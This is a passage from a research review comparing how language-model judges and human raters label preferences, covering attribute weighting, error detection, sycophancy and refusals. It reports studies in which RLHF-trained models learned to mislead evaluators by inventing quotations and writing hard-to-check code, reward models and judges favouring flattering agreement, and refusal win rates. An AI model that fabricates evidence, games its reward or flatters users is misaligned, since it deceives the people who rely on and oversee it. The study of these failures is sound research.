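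With these shared answers, all 19 judges had positive weights for correctness, but its relative importance varied. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions, and its predecessor, Gemma-3-27B, gave more weight to empathy. A developer who replaces a judge with a newer model from the same family may therefore get different training labels, even if both models describe the responses the same way.

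It is harder to tell how much of the disagreement between judges comes from different weights. Cao and colleagues examined cases where two judges both gave consistent answers on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with 21.8% of cases where they disagreed on at least one attribute. Different weights could explain the 14.5%, but so could noise or attributes on which one of the judges gave no consistent answer. Raising the minimum from 20 shared attributes to 40 lowered the rate to 7.5%. This drop would be expected if missing answers caused some of the disagreement, but the stricter rule also selects pairs of responses with more obvious differences.

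Another test swaps one component at a time. Replacing a judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B lowered the accuracy of the predictions from 82.2% to 79.9%. Replacing the judge's attribute answers and keeping its weights lowered it to 73.9%. Cao and colleagues warn that these drops don't show how much each component contributes to the differences between judges, because a full set of attribute answers contains far more information than 87 weights. Still, the result suggests that judges differ in what they notice as well as in how they weigh it. Their weights clearly differ, and refitting them to a dataset's labels brings most judges closer to those labels.

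### What seven people saw in 23 pairs

The human part of the study is much smaller. Seven raters judged 23 selected pairs: 21 where the judges disagreed and two controls. For each pair, they chose an overall winner and then answered two or three attribute questions, 55 in total. On the 21 disputed pairs, the raters agreed with each other on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attribute comparisons.

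People and judges also described the responses similarly. The human majority and the judges' majority picked the same response on 54 of the 55 attribute questions. On the other, which was about humour, the human vote was tied. But the two majorities chose the same overall winner in only 13 of the 22 pairs that had a human majority.

In case 9, a user wants to tell a business partner that the user's company would like to write the first draft of a contract. Response A is a long, formal email and response B is a short one. All seven raters found A warmer and B more direct, and so did every judge that gave consistent answers. But the judges preferred A by 15 to 6, while people preferred B by 4 to 3. The two groups may have weighed the same qualities differently. However, response A breaks off mid-sentence in the source data, so some raters may have disliked it because it was unfinished, and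 one changed vote would have reversed the human majority.

Case 11 is more convincing. A user greets the chatbot as Obi-Wan Kenobi, a character from Star Wars. In response A, the chatbot explains that it is an AI, and in response B, it plays the character. Human raters and judges agreed that B was more creative and that A was more open about its limitations. Six human raters chose B and one abstained, but the judges preferred A by 12 to 9.

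These cases show that people and judges can agree on attributes but disagree on the winner, but not how often this happens. Cao and colleagues selected nearly all of the pairs because the judges were divided on them, so changing one or two votes would often have reversed the judges' majority. People matched these majorities in roughly half of the pairs, which is about what one would expect even if people and judges had the same priorities. The raters also chose a winner before answering the attribute questions, so their choices may have influenced their answers.

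The largest gap is that most of the questions were about style and tone, such as warmth, humour, conciseness or the use of examples, which a reader can see without looking anything up. They don't show whether people notice false claims as often as judges do, and correctness is also where the judges agreed least with each other. For the invented example above, the human part of the study therefore supports the assumption that people and judges both notice B's extra length, but not that both notice A's greater accuracy.

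### How similar judges are to each other and to people

Older evidence suggests that a judge's size matters more than its developer. In a comparison that included models from 2023, Li and colleagues correlated the fitted weights of each pair of annotators, then averaged the correlations over the kinds of request. The average similarity was 0.83 among models with fewer than 14 billion parameters and 0.88 among models with more than 30 billion, but only 0.74 between the two groups. The average was 0.81 both within and between model series.

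People and GPT-4-Turbo each had preferences unlike those of most other models, and both were most similar to Qwen-72B. Noise in the pooled human votes probably explains some of the difference between people and judges. Differences in what they noticed may also contribute. GPT-4-Turbo supplied the property ratings for every annotator, so a small model that couldn't detect an error would appear to give errors little weight. Small models may have resembled each other partly because they missed the same things.

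Li and colleagues also compared models before and after alignment training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For nine of the ten base models, the average similarity to their aligned versions was between 0.84 and 0.96. LLaMA-2-7B scored only 0.52, but its choices were so inconsistent that the regression predicted only 63% of them. The models did choose more decisively after alignment training. Before it, LLaMA-2-70B's average gap in log-probability between the answers "A" and "B" was 0.68, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 2 to 1. In its aligned versions, the average gap was 4.06, or about 58 to 1.

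This suggests that judges' preferences in 2023 came mainly from their initial training on text, and that alignment training made those preferences more pronounced. This may not hold for current models, which developers train very differently. The similarity scores also aren't comparable with the 0.609 from Cao and colleagues, who used different attributes and let each judge supply its own descriptions.

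### When a single weight is misleading

All of these comparisons assume that each attribute has a separate effect. Kitch and Shah (2026) drop this assumption in *Learning What Evaluators Value*. They estimate a preference function, which maps an evaluator's scores on separate criteria, such as a scientific paper's soundness, contribution and presentation, to the overall score. The only requirement is that raising one criterion's score never lowers the overall score. Because the evaluators score the criteria themselves, the function describes how they weigh the criteria, not what they notice.

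A single weight can mislead. Suppose an evaluator's overall score is always the lower of its accuracy and detail scores. This evaluator treats the two criteria identically. But in a dataset where nearly every response is accurate, detail is usually the lower score, so a linear regression gives it almost all of the weight. In a dataset of detailed but unreliable responses, accuracy gets almost all of the weight instead. Kitch and Shah prove that when some combinations of scores are much more common than others, linear weights can reverse the true order of importance.

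Their algorithm fits a function that never decreases and penalizes departures from a linear model. It sets the penalty's size by checking predictions on data left out of the fitting, so it stays close to a linear model when that works well. On hotel ratings, it reduced the part of the error that a better model could remove by as much as 69% compared with linear regression, although the gain was modest next to the noise in the ratings.

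Kitch and Shah also used the method to compare human reviewers of scientific papers with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o combined criteria in a way closer to the human reviewers' and was more consistent from one review to the next. Both models date from 2024, and the comparison mainly demonstrates the method.

The same approach would be harder to apply to some of the attributes on which people and judges differ. One can reasonably assume that more soundness never makes a paper worse, but a longer response can be better or worse. In the data from Cao and colleagues, choosing the more verbose response matched 79% of the labels in Nectar, a dataset with AI labels, but only 27% in the benchmark PPE Best-of-K.

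## Factual errors and confident wrong answers

A regression by Li and colleagues on Chatbot Arena pairs provides the clearest evidence that a judge can penalise errors more heavily than people do. GPT-4-Turbo listed the errors in each response and graded them as minor (barely affecting whether the response is correct overall), moderate (affecting it) or severe (making the response "totally wrong"). The table shows the chance that a response wins if it has fewer errors of one grade and ties with the other response on everything else, averaged over the kinds of request.

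| Annotator | Fewer minor errors | Fewer moderate errors | Fewer severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50.1% | 58.0% | 76.2% |
| Highest of the other 31 judges | 50.5% | 55.7% | 65.3% |

The regression weight for avoiding severe errors is 0.53 for people and 1.16 for GPT-4-Turbo, a little over twice as high. Some of this gap comes from noise in the pooled human votes.

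The order of the weights is less sensitive to noise, and by that measure people look more careful. Avoiding severe errors was among people's top three properties for 8 of the 11 kinds of request (counting unsafe prompts as one kind), and among GPT-4-Turbo's top three for all 11. The exceptions for people were advice, code and functional writing, such as job applications. For code, people's top three were novelty, rich information and length, perhaps because many voters never ran the code.

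The last row of the table shows that none of the other 31 judges was much more sensitive to severe errors than people were, so the large gap is specific to GPT-4-Turbo. It may have been better at spotting errors than the other models, most of which were small. But it was also the only judge whose choices were compared with its own list of errors.

### The circularity objection

GPT-4-Turbo listed the errors and chose the winners in separate calls, but the same factual mistake can affect both. When it does, the judge looks more careful than it is, and a user who knows the correct fact looks less careful.

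GPT-4-Turbo's list of errors can be unreliable, as one annotated example shows. A user wanted an itinerary for Saturday, June 11th in Paris, with vegan food and no museums. The longer response described two restaurants as vegan bakeries. GPT-4-Turbo listed both descriptions as false, but graded one as severe and the other as moderate. It also objected to the date "June 11th, 2021" because the user hadn't specified a year, but missed that June 11th was a Friday in 2021. The user chose the other itinerary, which had only one listed error, so these mistakes did little harm. In a closer pair, they could have changed which response appeared to have fewer severe errors.

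When the researchers reviewed 50 pairs, they rejected 28 of the 188 listed errors, or 15%, and found the list incomplete for 10 of the 100 responses. They accepted everything on the list for only 75 responses. The review shows that most of the listed errors were real, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the researchers didn't check whether GPT-4-Turbo's choices tended to follow its false entries.

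A rough calculation shows how much circularity could explain. Suppose people and GPT-4-Turbo care equally about severe errors, and each picks the response they believe has fewer of them 76.2% of the time. Suppose also that people always know which response that is, but GPT-4-Turbo's list is wrong in 15% of pairs. If the two responses in those pairs are equally accurate, people choose between them at random, and would appear to favour the more accurate response 72.3% of the time (0.85 × 76.2% + 0.15 × 50%). If the list instead names the more accurate response as the worse one in all of those pairs, the figure falls to 68.3%.

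The observed figure was 62.9%, so under these assumptions circularity explains roughly 30% to 60% of the gap. But if the list were wrong in 25% of pairs, the worst case would be 63.1%, and circularity would explain nearly the whole gap. The review was lenient, so 15% is probably too low.

The way Li and colleagues selected their data also favours the judge. They first had GPT-4-Turbo mark whether it knew enough to check the responses, and excluded the samples where it marked that it didn't. It would presumably have been most likely to miss errors on those samples as a judge.

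The same problem still affects new work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) warns against trusting judges' verdicts, but people supplied the correct labels for only 15 of the 54 directories in one of its benchmarks. A model labelled the other 39, after the researchers tuned it until its scores were within 0.3 of human scores on average. The researchers acknowledge that their paper argues against this arrangement, but say the alternative was no benchmark. The small average difference is reassuring, but the labelling model and the judge under test could still make the same mistakes.

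GPT-4-Turbo probably penalised severe errors more than the voters did, but the true difference could be much smaller than 13 points.

### Confident responses hide their errors

Annotators can see at a glance that a response has headings, but checking a date or a dosage can take several minutes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers mark ten types of error in 900 outputs (news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions). Another group rated the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5. Factual errors lowered the quality ratings, but much less than refusals did.

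The workers also had trouble judging accuracy separately from other qualities. As a test, the researchers sometimes showed them a response to a different prompt. An irrelevant response can be accurate, and the instructions said to judge factuality regardless of the request, but the workers marked factual errors in these responses more often. They may have decided that the response was bad and then assumed that it contained mistakes.

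In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone. They gave five models a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Other versions asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline had no style instruction. Crowd workers checked the resulting 1,500 outputs, and the researchers checked 300 of them to estimate the true error rates. The table shows how often each group marked a factual error, excluding refusals.

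| Style of response | Crowd workers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the authors found the most. The workers marked errors over half as often as the authors did in cautious responses, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. Complex language didn't have a similar effect. The workers marked errors in 5.1% of the simply worded responses and 4.4% of the complex ones.

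The cautious responses may have contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. But the sample works out at only about 60 responses per style, so the error rates for cautious and assertive responses probably rest on about 6 and 14 responses with errors, and the difference between them could be due to chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be chance, although the researchers knew what they were testing and may have looked harder for errors.

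Lack of time is a likely reason for the workers' low rates. Their instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour. At that hourly pay, a worker had less than three minutes to check two responses for seven types of error.

### Training can make errors harder to spot

If people miss errors in convincing responses, a model trained on their labels could learn to be convincing instead of correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on reading comprehension and programming.

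In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged the model's responses to 250 questions, both before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them. The correct answers for the reading task came from people who had no time limit, and a program counted as correct only if it passed a full set of tests.

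Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model that learned from Chatbot Arena votes. There weren't enough human labels to train a reward model for programming, so the programming model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had relied on a few simple tests in a pilot study.

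| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After | Wrong responses accepted before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but evaluators approved their responses more often, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the order of the table. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Their error rate rose by much more than their approval rate, so they must have started rejecting more correct answers too.

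The evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540), so laziness doesn't explain the results.

The trained reading model invented more believable evidence. In one case, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, yet its error was easier to find.

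When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong responses misled people much less often. So the problem is the flawed reward, and reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce misleading models.

These numbers may not generalise far, because the models date from 2023 and had only about 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were hard to check in the time allowed. More importantly, neither this experiment nor the one on assertiveness had a model judge rate the same responses. A judge can search a long passage for an invented quotation much faster than a person can, so it might well do better on the reading task, but a confident tone might also mislead it.

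### Voters still favour accuracy

People who miss many errors can still favour accurate responses on average. In 10,000 English-language Chatbot Arena conversations from June to August 2024, Findeis and colleagues found that more factually correct responses had 11 more wins than losses per 100 pairs, a strength of 0.11. Only structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16) scored higher, and making more confident statements was just behind at 0.10.

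The 0.11 could be too low or too high, because Gemini-2.5-Flash was unreliable at labelling this trait. If its mistakes were random, the true strength is considerably higher, but some of the 0.11 may reflect confidence or formatting instead.

This is consistent with the result for the policy that Wen and colleagues trained on Arena votes. The voters compared responses from ordinary models, and in such pairs the more accurate response is often better in other ways as well. Training, however, pushes the policy toward whatever responses the reward model scores highest. If fabricated evidence tends to sway voters, the policy can learn to fabricate it, even though the more accurate response won most of the original comparisons.

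### Judges on questions they can't answer

Testing whether judges recognize correct answers requires pairs of responses where the right answer is known independently. *JudgeBench* (Tan and colleagues, 2024) has 350 such pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response, on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. According to a review of the field, *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), even strong judges such as GPT-4o often did only slightly better than random guessing. Reward models were right on 59% to 64% of pairs.

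The pairs were deliberately difficult, and GPT-4o is from 2024. Current models are far better at mathematics and coding, so they should also be better at judging these pairs. But the result shows that a preference for accuracy helps little if the judge can't tell which response is accurate.

*No Free Labels* (2025) examines this dependence on the judge's own ability, using 160 business and finance questions and 1,200 responses that people had marked as correct or incorrect. Judges' grades were a poor guide to correctness on the hardest questions. The paper also warns that a weak judge becomes less useful as the model it grades gets stronger.

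Here is a simple way to see why. Suppose a judge solves each question itself and picks the response that matches its own answer. If neither response matches, it guesses. Let $q$ be the chance that the judge's answer is right, and let $s$ be the chance that, when the judge is wrong, it has made the same mistake as the incorrect response. It then picks the correct response with probability

$$q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)(1-s)$$

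Suppose a judge that cannot answer a question shares the incorrect response's mistake with probability $s = 0.5$ and otherwise guesses. If it can answer 90% of the questions, it picks the correct response 92.5% of the time. If it can answer only 30%, it picks the correct response 47.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. With the same knowledge but no shared mistakes, it would be right 65% of the time. A judge that shares the response's mistake therefore does worse than one that does not know the answer and guesses. Shared mistakes are especially likely when the judge and the model that wrote the response come from the same model family or learned from similar data.

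Real judges don't always solve the question first, and they can sometimes spot a bad argument without knowing the answer. The formula still illustrates a risk for training, because the judge may systematically mark down correct responses to questions that the policy can answer and the judge can't. Cao and colleagues found that judges who pick different winners often disagree about factual accuracy, which is less surprising if each judge relies on its own answer.

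In a more realistic test, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave language models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Their average accuracy on substance was below 40%, and the human examiners thought the work would fail outright under real conditions. When another language model graded the answers, its results differed substantially from the human assessments. The difference is consistent with models being unable to reliably grade legal reasoning they can't yet produce, though disagreement over how to mark an essay could also contribute.

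### Giving the judge the answer

A judge with a reference answer mostly has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, which is much easier than working out whether a response is right without one. The no-reference maths prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025), for example, contains only the problem and the proposed solution, and the judge must finish with a yes or no.

In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a language-model judge received the correct answer to each factual question and decided whether a model had given it. A person labelled 50 responses from each model for each type of question, using the same guidelines. The person and the judge agreed on 98.0% of the responses to questions with one correct answer and 99.3% of the responses to questions with several. These figures come from only one annotator. The questions also had short answers, so the results don't show that a judge can find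 one false claim in a long response.

A judge can also fail to use the reference. Suppose a company has changed its chief executive since the judge was trained. The reference and the response both name the new one, but the judge marks the response wrong because its training data named the old one. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies such failures, in which a judge relies on its own knowledge when it should rely on the reference provided.

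One of the prompts in *Do Before You Judge* (2025) has the judge solve the question step by step, then compare its own answer with both the reference and the response. This might help the judge detect a faulty reference, but it also puts the judge's own answer back into the comparison, which could make this type of failure more common.

Someone also has to write the references. People wrote them for all 160 questions in *No Free Labels*, but doing this for tens of thousands of training prompts would remove much of the cost advantage of a model judge. A judge can write its own reference, as GPT-4-Turbo did for Li and colleagues. This can stop a persuasive response from influencing the judge's solution, but it doesn't give the judge knowledge it lacks. Many prompts, such as a request for advice on a difficult conversation with a parent, also have no single correct answer.

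### Giving people a model's help

Developers could instead keep human annotators and give them a model to help with checking. Wen and colleagues write that a model can criticise the response, write test cases for a program, break the task into smaller parts or argue one side of a debate. They didn't try any of these methods with their own evaluators, and they note that most tests of such methods haven't used subtle, misleading errors.

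Assistance can also mislead annotators. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Si and colleagues, which found that people rely too much on a model's explanation when it is convincing but wrong. An annotator who accepts a mistaken critique of a correct response produces the same wrong label as a judge that made the mistake itself. Asking for quotations or test results that the annotator can verify should reduce this risk, but verifying them takes time, and lack of time is one of the main reasons people miss errors.

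## Agreement with the user's stated views

Two studies seem to conflict on whether people or language-model judges more strongly reward responses that agree with an opinion in the prompt. Li and colleagues analysed response pairs from Chatbot Arena, 388 of which had prompts that expressed a subjective stance. On those prompts, people's most preferred property was support for the user's stance, ahead of rich information and good formatting. GPT-4-Turbo's most preferred property was the absence of severe errors, and support for the user's stance was not in its top three.

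Bharadwaj and colleagues compared how people and language models judged edited pairs of responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

### Rankings and rates

Li and colleagues rank response properties by how much a single annotator rewards them, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues compare how much different annotators reward one quality at a time. A judge can reward agreement with the user more than people do and still reward accuracy more than agreement. The weights below are invented.

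| | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for supporting the user's view | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Weight for fewer severe errors | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Chance that the supportive response wins if both are equally accurate | 60% | 73% |
| Chance that it wins if it has more severe errors | 52% | 45% |

In the Arena data, support for the user's views matters most to people, while the judge gives the most weight to accuracy. In the edited pairs, where the responses are equally accurate, the judge picks the supportive one more often. Both findings can be true, though each has its own problems.

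### What counts as support

Li and colleagues defined "stance" broadly. In the request for a Paris itinerary, GPT-4-Turbo identified the user's wish to avoid museums and preference for vegan food as stances. It rated the shorter itinerary as strongly supporting both, and the longer one as weakly opposing the first because it included a museum. The user chose the shorter itinerary. That vote counts in the regression as evidence that people like support for their stances, but the user may simply have wanted the itinerary they asked for.

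The regression has a separate property for satisfying explicit constraints, which should account for some of this effect. However, GPT-4-Turbo also listed the museums and the vegan food as constraints, so the two properties overlap. If many of the 388 prompts are similar, people's apparent preference for agreement is partly a preference for responses that follow instructions.

The difference between the responses in the edited pairs is closer to flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues used questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" They told GPT-4o to make one version validate the user's perspective and mirror their language, without overdoing it, and to remove such language from the other. In the paper's illustration, the agreeable version praises the user's question about exercise as insightful. Someone could find that praise irritating and still want a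 response that agrees with them.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, warns that an evaluator can confuse politeness with endorsing a false premise. It recommends varying the user's position. If a judge favours criticism of modern art for a user who dislikes it and praise for a user who loves it, the judge is rewarding agreement. If it favours the warmer response both times, it may just be rewarding warmth. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't reverse the opinions in their questions, so their result could reflect either.

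The human raters' rate, near 50%, is also weak evidence that they are indifferent to agreement with the user's views. The three raters were unanimous on only about 22% of the 85 pairs that produced a clear majority. Random votes would produce about the same rate, so the raters may have had conflicting tastes or struggled to see a difference. The judges' rates of 75% to 85% are much too far from 50% to be random.

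### Users and third-party annotators

Chatbot Arena voters write their own prompts, so a response that agrees with the user agrees with them. The crowd workers who labelled the edited pairs read a stranger's opinion and had less reason to enjoy seeing it confirmed. This could explain why people rewarded agreement in the Chatbot Arena study but not in the study of edited pairs.

It can't explain the judges' choices, because a judge is always a third party. Perhaps judges try to predict what the user would like, while crowd workers mostly report what they like themselves. The judges were told that each question came from a real user, but they were asked only which response was better.

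A larger comparison, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), took human preferences from three datasets and used Gemini 3 Flash Preview to grade the responses on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The researchers kept only conversations in which the user made a claim. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, crowd workers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries compared four responses at a time, and the researchers split these comparisons into pairs. The last column below leaves out pairs in which both responses were equally agreeable.

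| Dataset | Preferred response was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Win rate of the more agreeable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

On average, real users and workers playing the user rewarded agreement equally, and both rewarded it much less than the three judges did on the edited pairs. If a reward model's only input were which response is more agreeable, training it on the Arena labels would produce a bonus of about 0.36 points for agreement. Training it on labels from a judge that picks the agreeable response 80% of the time would produce a bonus of about 1.4 points. The comparison is rough because the edited pairs differ mainly in agreeableness, while the natural pairs differ in many other ways that can outweigh it.

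Agreement is also often the right response, and confirming a true claim isn't sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore separated the claims by type and validity. For each type, the next table gives the share of pairs where the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share where it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
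|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

The last row, which covers claims such as "I was right to read my partner's messages," is the best evidence that the annotator's role matters. Arena voters who made such claims themselves rewarded validation more than for any other type of claim in the table, while workers who were only playing the user barely rewarded it. Similarly, as the user's claim became more consequential, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

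The evidence is only suggestive, because the three datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions. Some types of claim may have just over 100 pairs, which would give a margin of error of roughly 13 points. None of these studies had the person who wrote the prompt and a stranger label the same two responses, which would be a cleaner test.

### Opinions and factual mistakes

A response can agree with a user's opinion about modern art and still be accurate, but agreeing with a false claim makes it inaccurate. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether human annotators favor agreement when accuracy is held equal. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, and a regression used those comparisons to predict which response the human chose. The regression correctly predicted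 71.3% of choices on new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that most affected a response's chance of winning, although an authoritative tone had a larger effect in some reruns. Even the strongest features changed that chance by only about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of winning in the labels. An assistant trained on these labels would therefore have some incentive both to agree with the user and to be accurate, and the two conflict when the user is wrong.

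Sharma and colleagues then tested that conflict with prompts that each stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The sycophantic responses were unusually persuasive because the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They then used Claude 2's reward model to compare these responses with two kinds of correction. Anthropic had trained that model on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness.

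The Claude 2 reward model preferred the sycophantic response to a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. This figure exaggerates the problem, because the sycophantic responses contained long arguments for the user's view. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but it still chose the sycophantic response for 45% of the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

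Five crowd workers compared each sycophantic response with a correction that came with an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, but they too did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Unlike the user, the workers didn't hold the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up. Their wrong choices probably came mostly from failing to spot the falsehood, whereas a user who holds the belief may also dislike being corrected.

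GPT-4-Turbo, by contrast, seemed to favour responses that corrected the user. Li and colleagues identified 401 prompts that contained a mistake or bias, and correcting it was the property GPT-4-Turbo preferred most. People put relevance first and the absence of severe errors second, and correcting the user wasn't in their top three. For chitchat and value judgements, people ranked correcting the user among their three least preferred properties. Some of this difference may again be circular, because GPT-4-Turbo decided which prompts contained mistakes and whether each response corrected them.

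The distinction between opinions and facts therefore explains part of the conflict. A judge could prefer an answer that agrees with the user about art and still prefer one that corrects a false date. But not every model that scores responses consistently favors the correct answer over the user's. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions where the user suggested an answer. The table shows how often a wrong suggestion made a reward model abandon the correct answer.

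| Reward model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 55.3% | 86.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 50.0% | 75.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 34.6% | 59.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 23.9% | 51.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 21.9% | 25.2% |

The responses only stated an answer, so the reward models had no reasoning to check and few clues besides the user's suggestion. Longer responses might reduce the effect, but even the best model in the table abandoned a correct answer to more than a fifth of the general-knowledge questions. On the mathematics questions, removing the internal signal for agreement with the user lowered the rate of abandoned correct answers to 42.2% for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B but raised it to 88.7% for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

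### The judge and its instructions

The conflicting studies also used different judges. One gave GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model, a one-line question, while Bharadwaj and colleagues gave three later models a longer prompt that allowed ties. Neither study ran the other's judges on its own pairs, so a change between generations of models could explain some of the difference in results.

Models also differ within a generation. The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the agreeable version about as often as people did, or slightly less. But they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of individual pairs, only a little better than chance. Cao and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B weighs empathy above correctness, so a judge like it could favour a comforting response over an accurate one, although empathy doesn't have to involve agreement.

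Instructions that never mention agreement can still make a judge reward it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The supportiveness rubric penalised responses that challenge the user's position, and the social harmony rubric included an instruction to avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A developer who asks for a supportive assistant could end up with such criteria without noticing.

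The researchers trained a small Llama model against each of 20 rubrics that rewarded particular values, and against 20 opposite rubrics that suppressed the same values. The models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test responses, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposite rubrics and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The difference appeared for all 20 values but was small, even though the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to encourage sycophancy. For 20 values picked at random, training a model to show the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

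More specific instructions can also help a judge recognise sycophancy. The grader in the same study received examples of inappropriate agreement and information about whether the user's claim was valid, and it matched the human majority on 275 of 299 responses (92%). A judge that picks a sycophantic response when asked which one is better may therefore be able to identify the sycophancy when asked about it directly. In that case, its choice would reflect how much weight it gives sycophancy more than a failure to detect it. The grader's accuracy also depended on knowing whether the claim was valid, which a judge labelling ordinary training pairs usually has to work out for itself.

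### User feedback and the GPT-4o withdrawal

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was sycophantic and published a post-mortem. GPT-4o was also one of the three judges Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, but their combined results don't show whether it was the most sycophantic.

Companies can collect ratings from users on their own conversations, for instance through a thumbs-up button. These ratings come from the person whose view is at stake, so they resemble Arena votes more than labels from third parties such as crowd workers. If the Arena results generalise, such ratings would reward validation especially strongly when users are wrong about a moral or personal matter.

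A rating given right after a response can't capture its later effects. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which sycophantic assistants made people more dependent, more overconfident and more extreme in their attitudes. It also mentions a backlash from users who had come to depend on GPT-4o. People can evidently value an assistant that is bad for them, but this evidence doesn't show how users would rate a sycophantic response against an honest one. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticises the field for not evaluating how people perceive sycophancy. Without such evaluations, it's hard to know whether users recognise flattery and like it anyway or mistake it for good advice.

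Preference labels are probably not the main source of sycophancy in assistants. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models and found that preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, Shapira and Benade showed that RLHF can increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on the bias in the preference comparisons. By that logic, training on Community Alignment's labels would discourage validation of invalid moral claims, while training on Chatbot Arena votes would encourage it.

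## Refusals, hedging and admitted limitations

A chat assistant can fail to give a straight answer in three ways, which preference studies often group together. It can refuse on ethical grounds ("I can't help you hack a computer"), say it is unable to help ("I don't have access to real-time data"), or answer but express doubt ("I'm not sure, but the next prime number is 53"). People and model judges differ most over ethical refusals, which users rate much lower than model judges do.

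### Ethical and technical refusals

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared users' votes on 49,938 single-turn pairs from Chatbot Arena with the verdicts of two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. A classifier labeled about 2.7% of the responses as ethical refusals and 3.2% as technical refusals, which cite a limit of the model such as missing information. Refusals that gave both kinds of reason counted as ethical.

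| Annotator | Ethical refusals: won / lost / tied | Technical refusals: won / lost / tied | Normal answers: won / lost / tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8% / 51% / 41% | 16% / 46% / 39% | 36% / 33% / 31% |
| GPT-4o | 31% / 50% / 19% | 27% / 59% / 14% | 46% / 44% / 9% |
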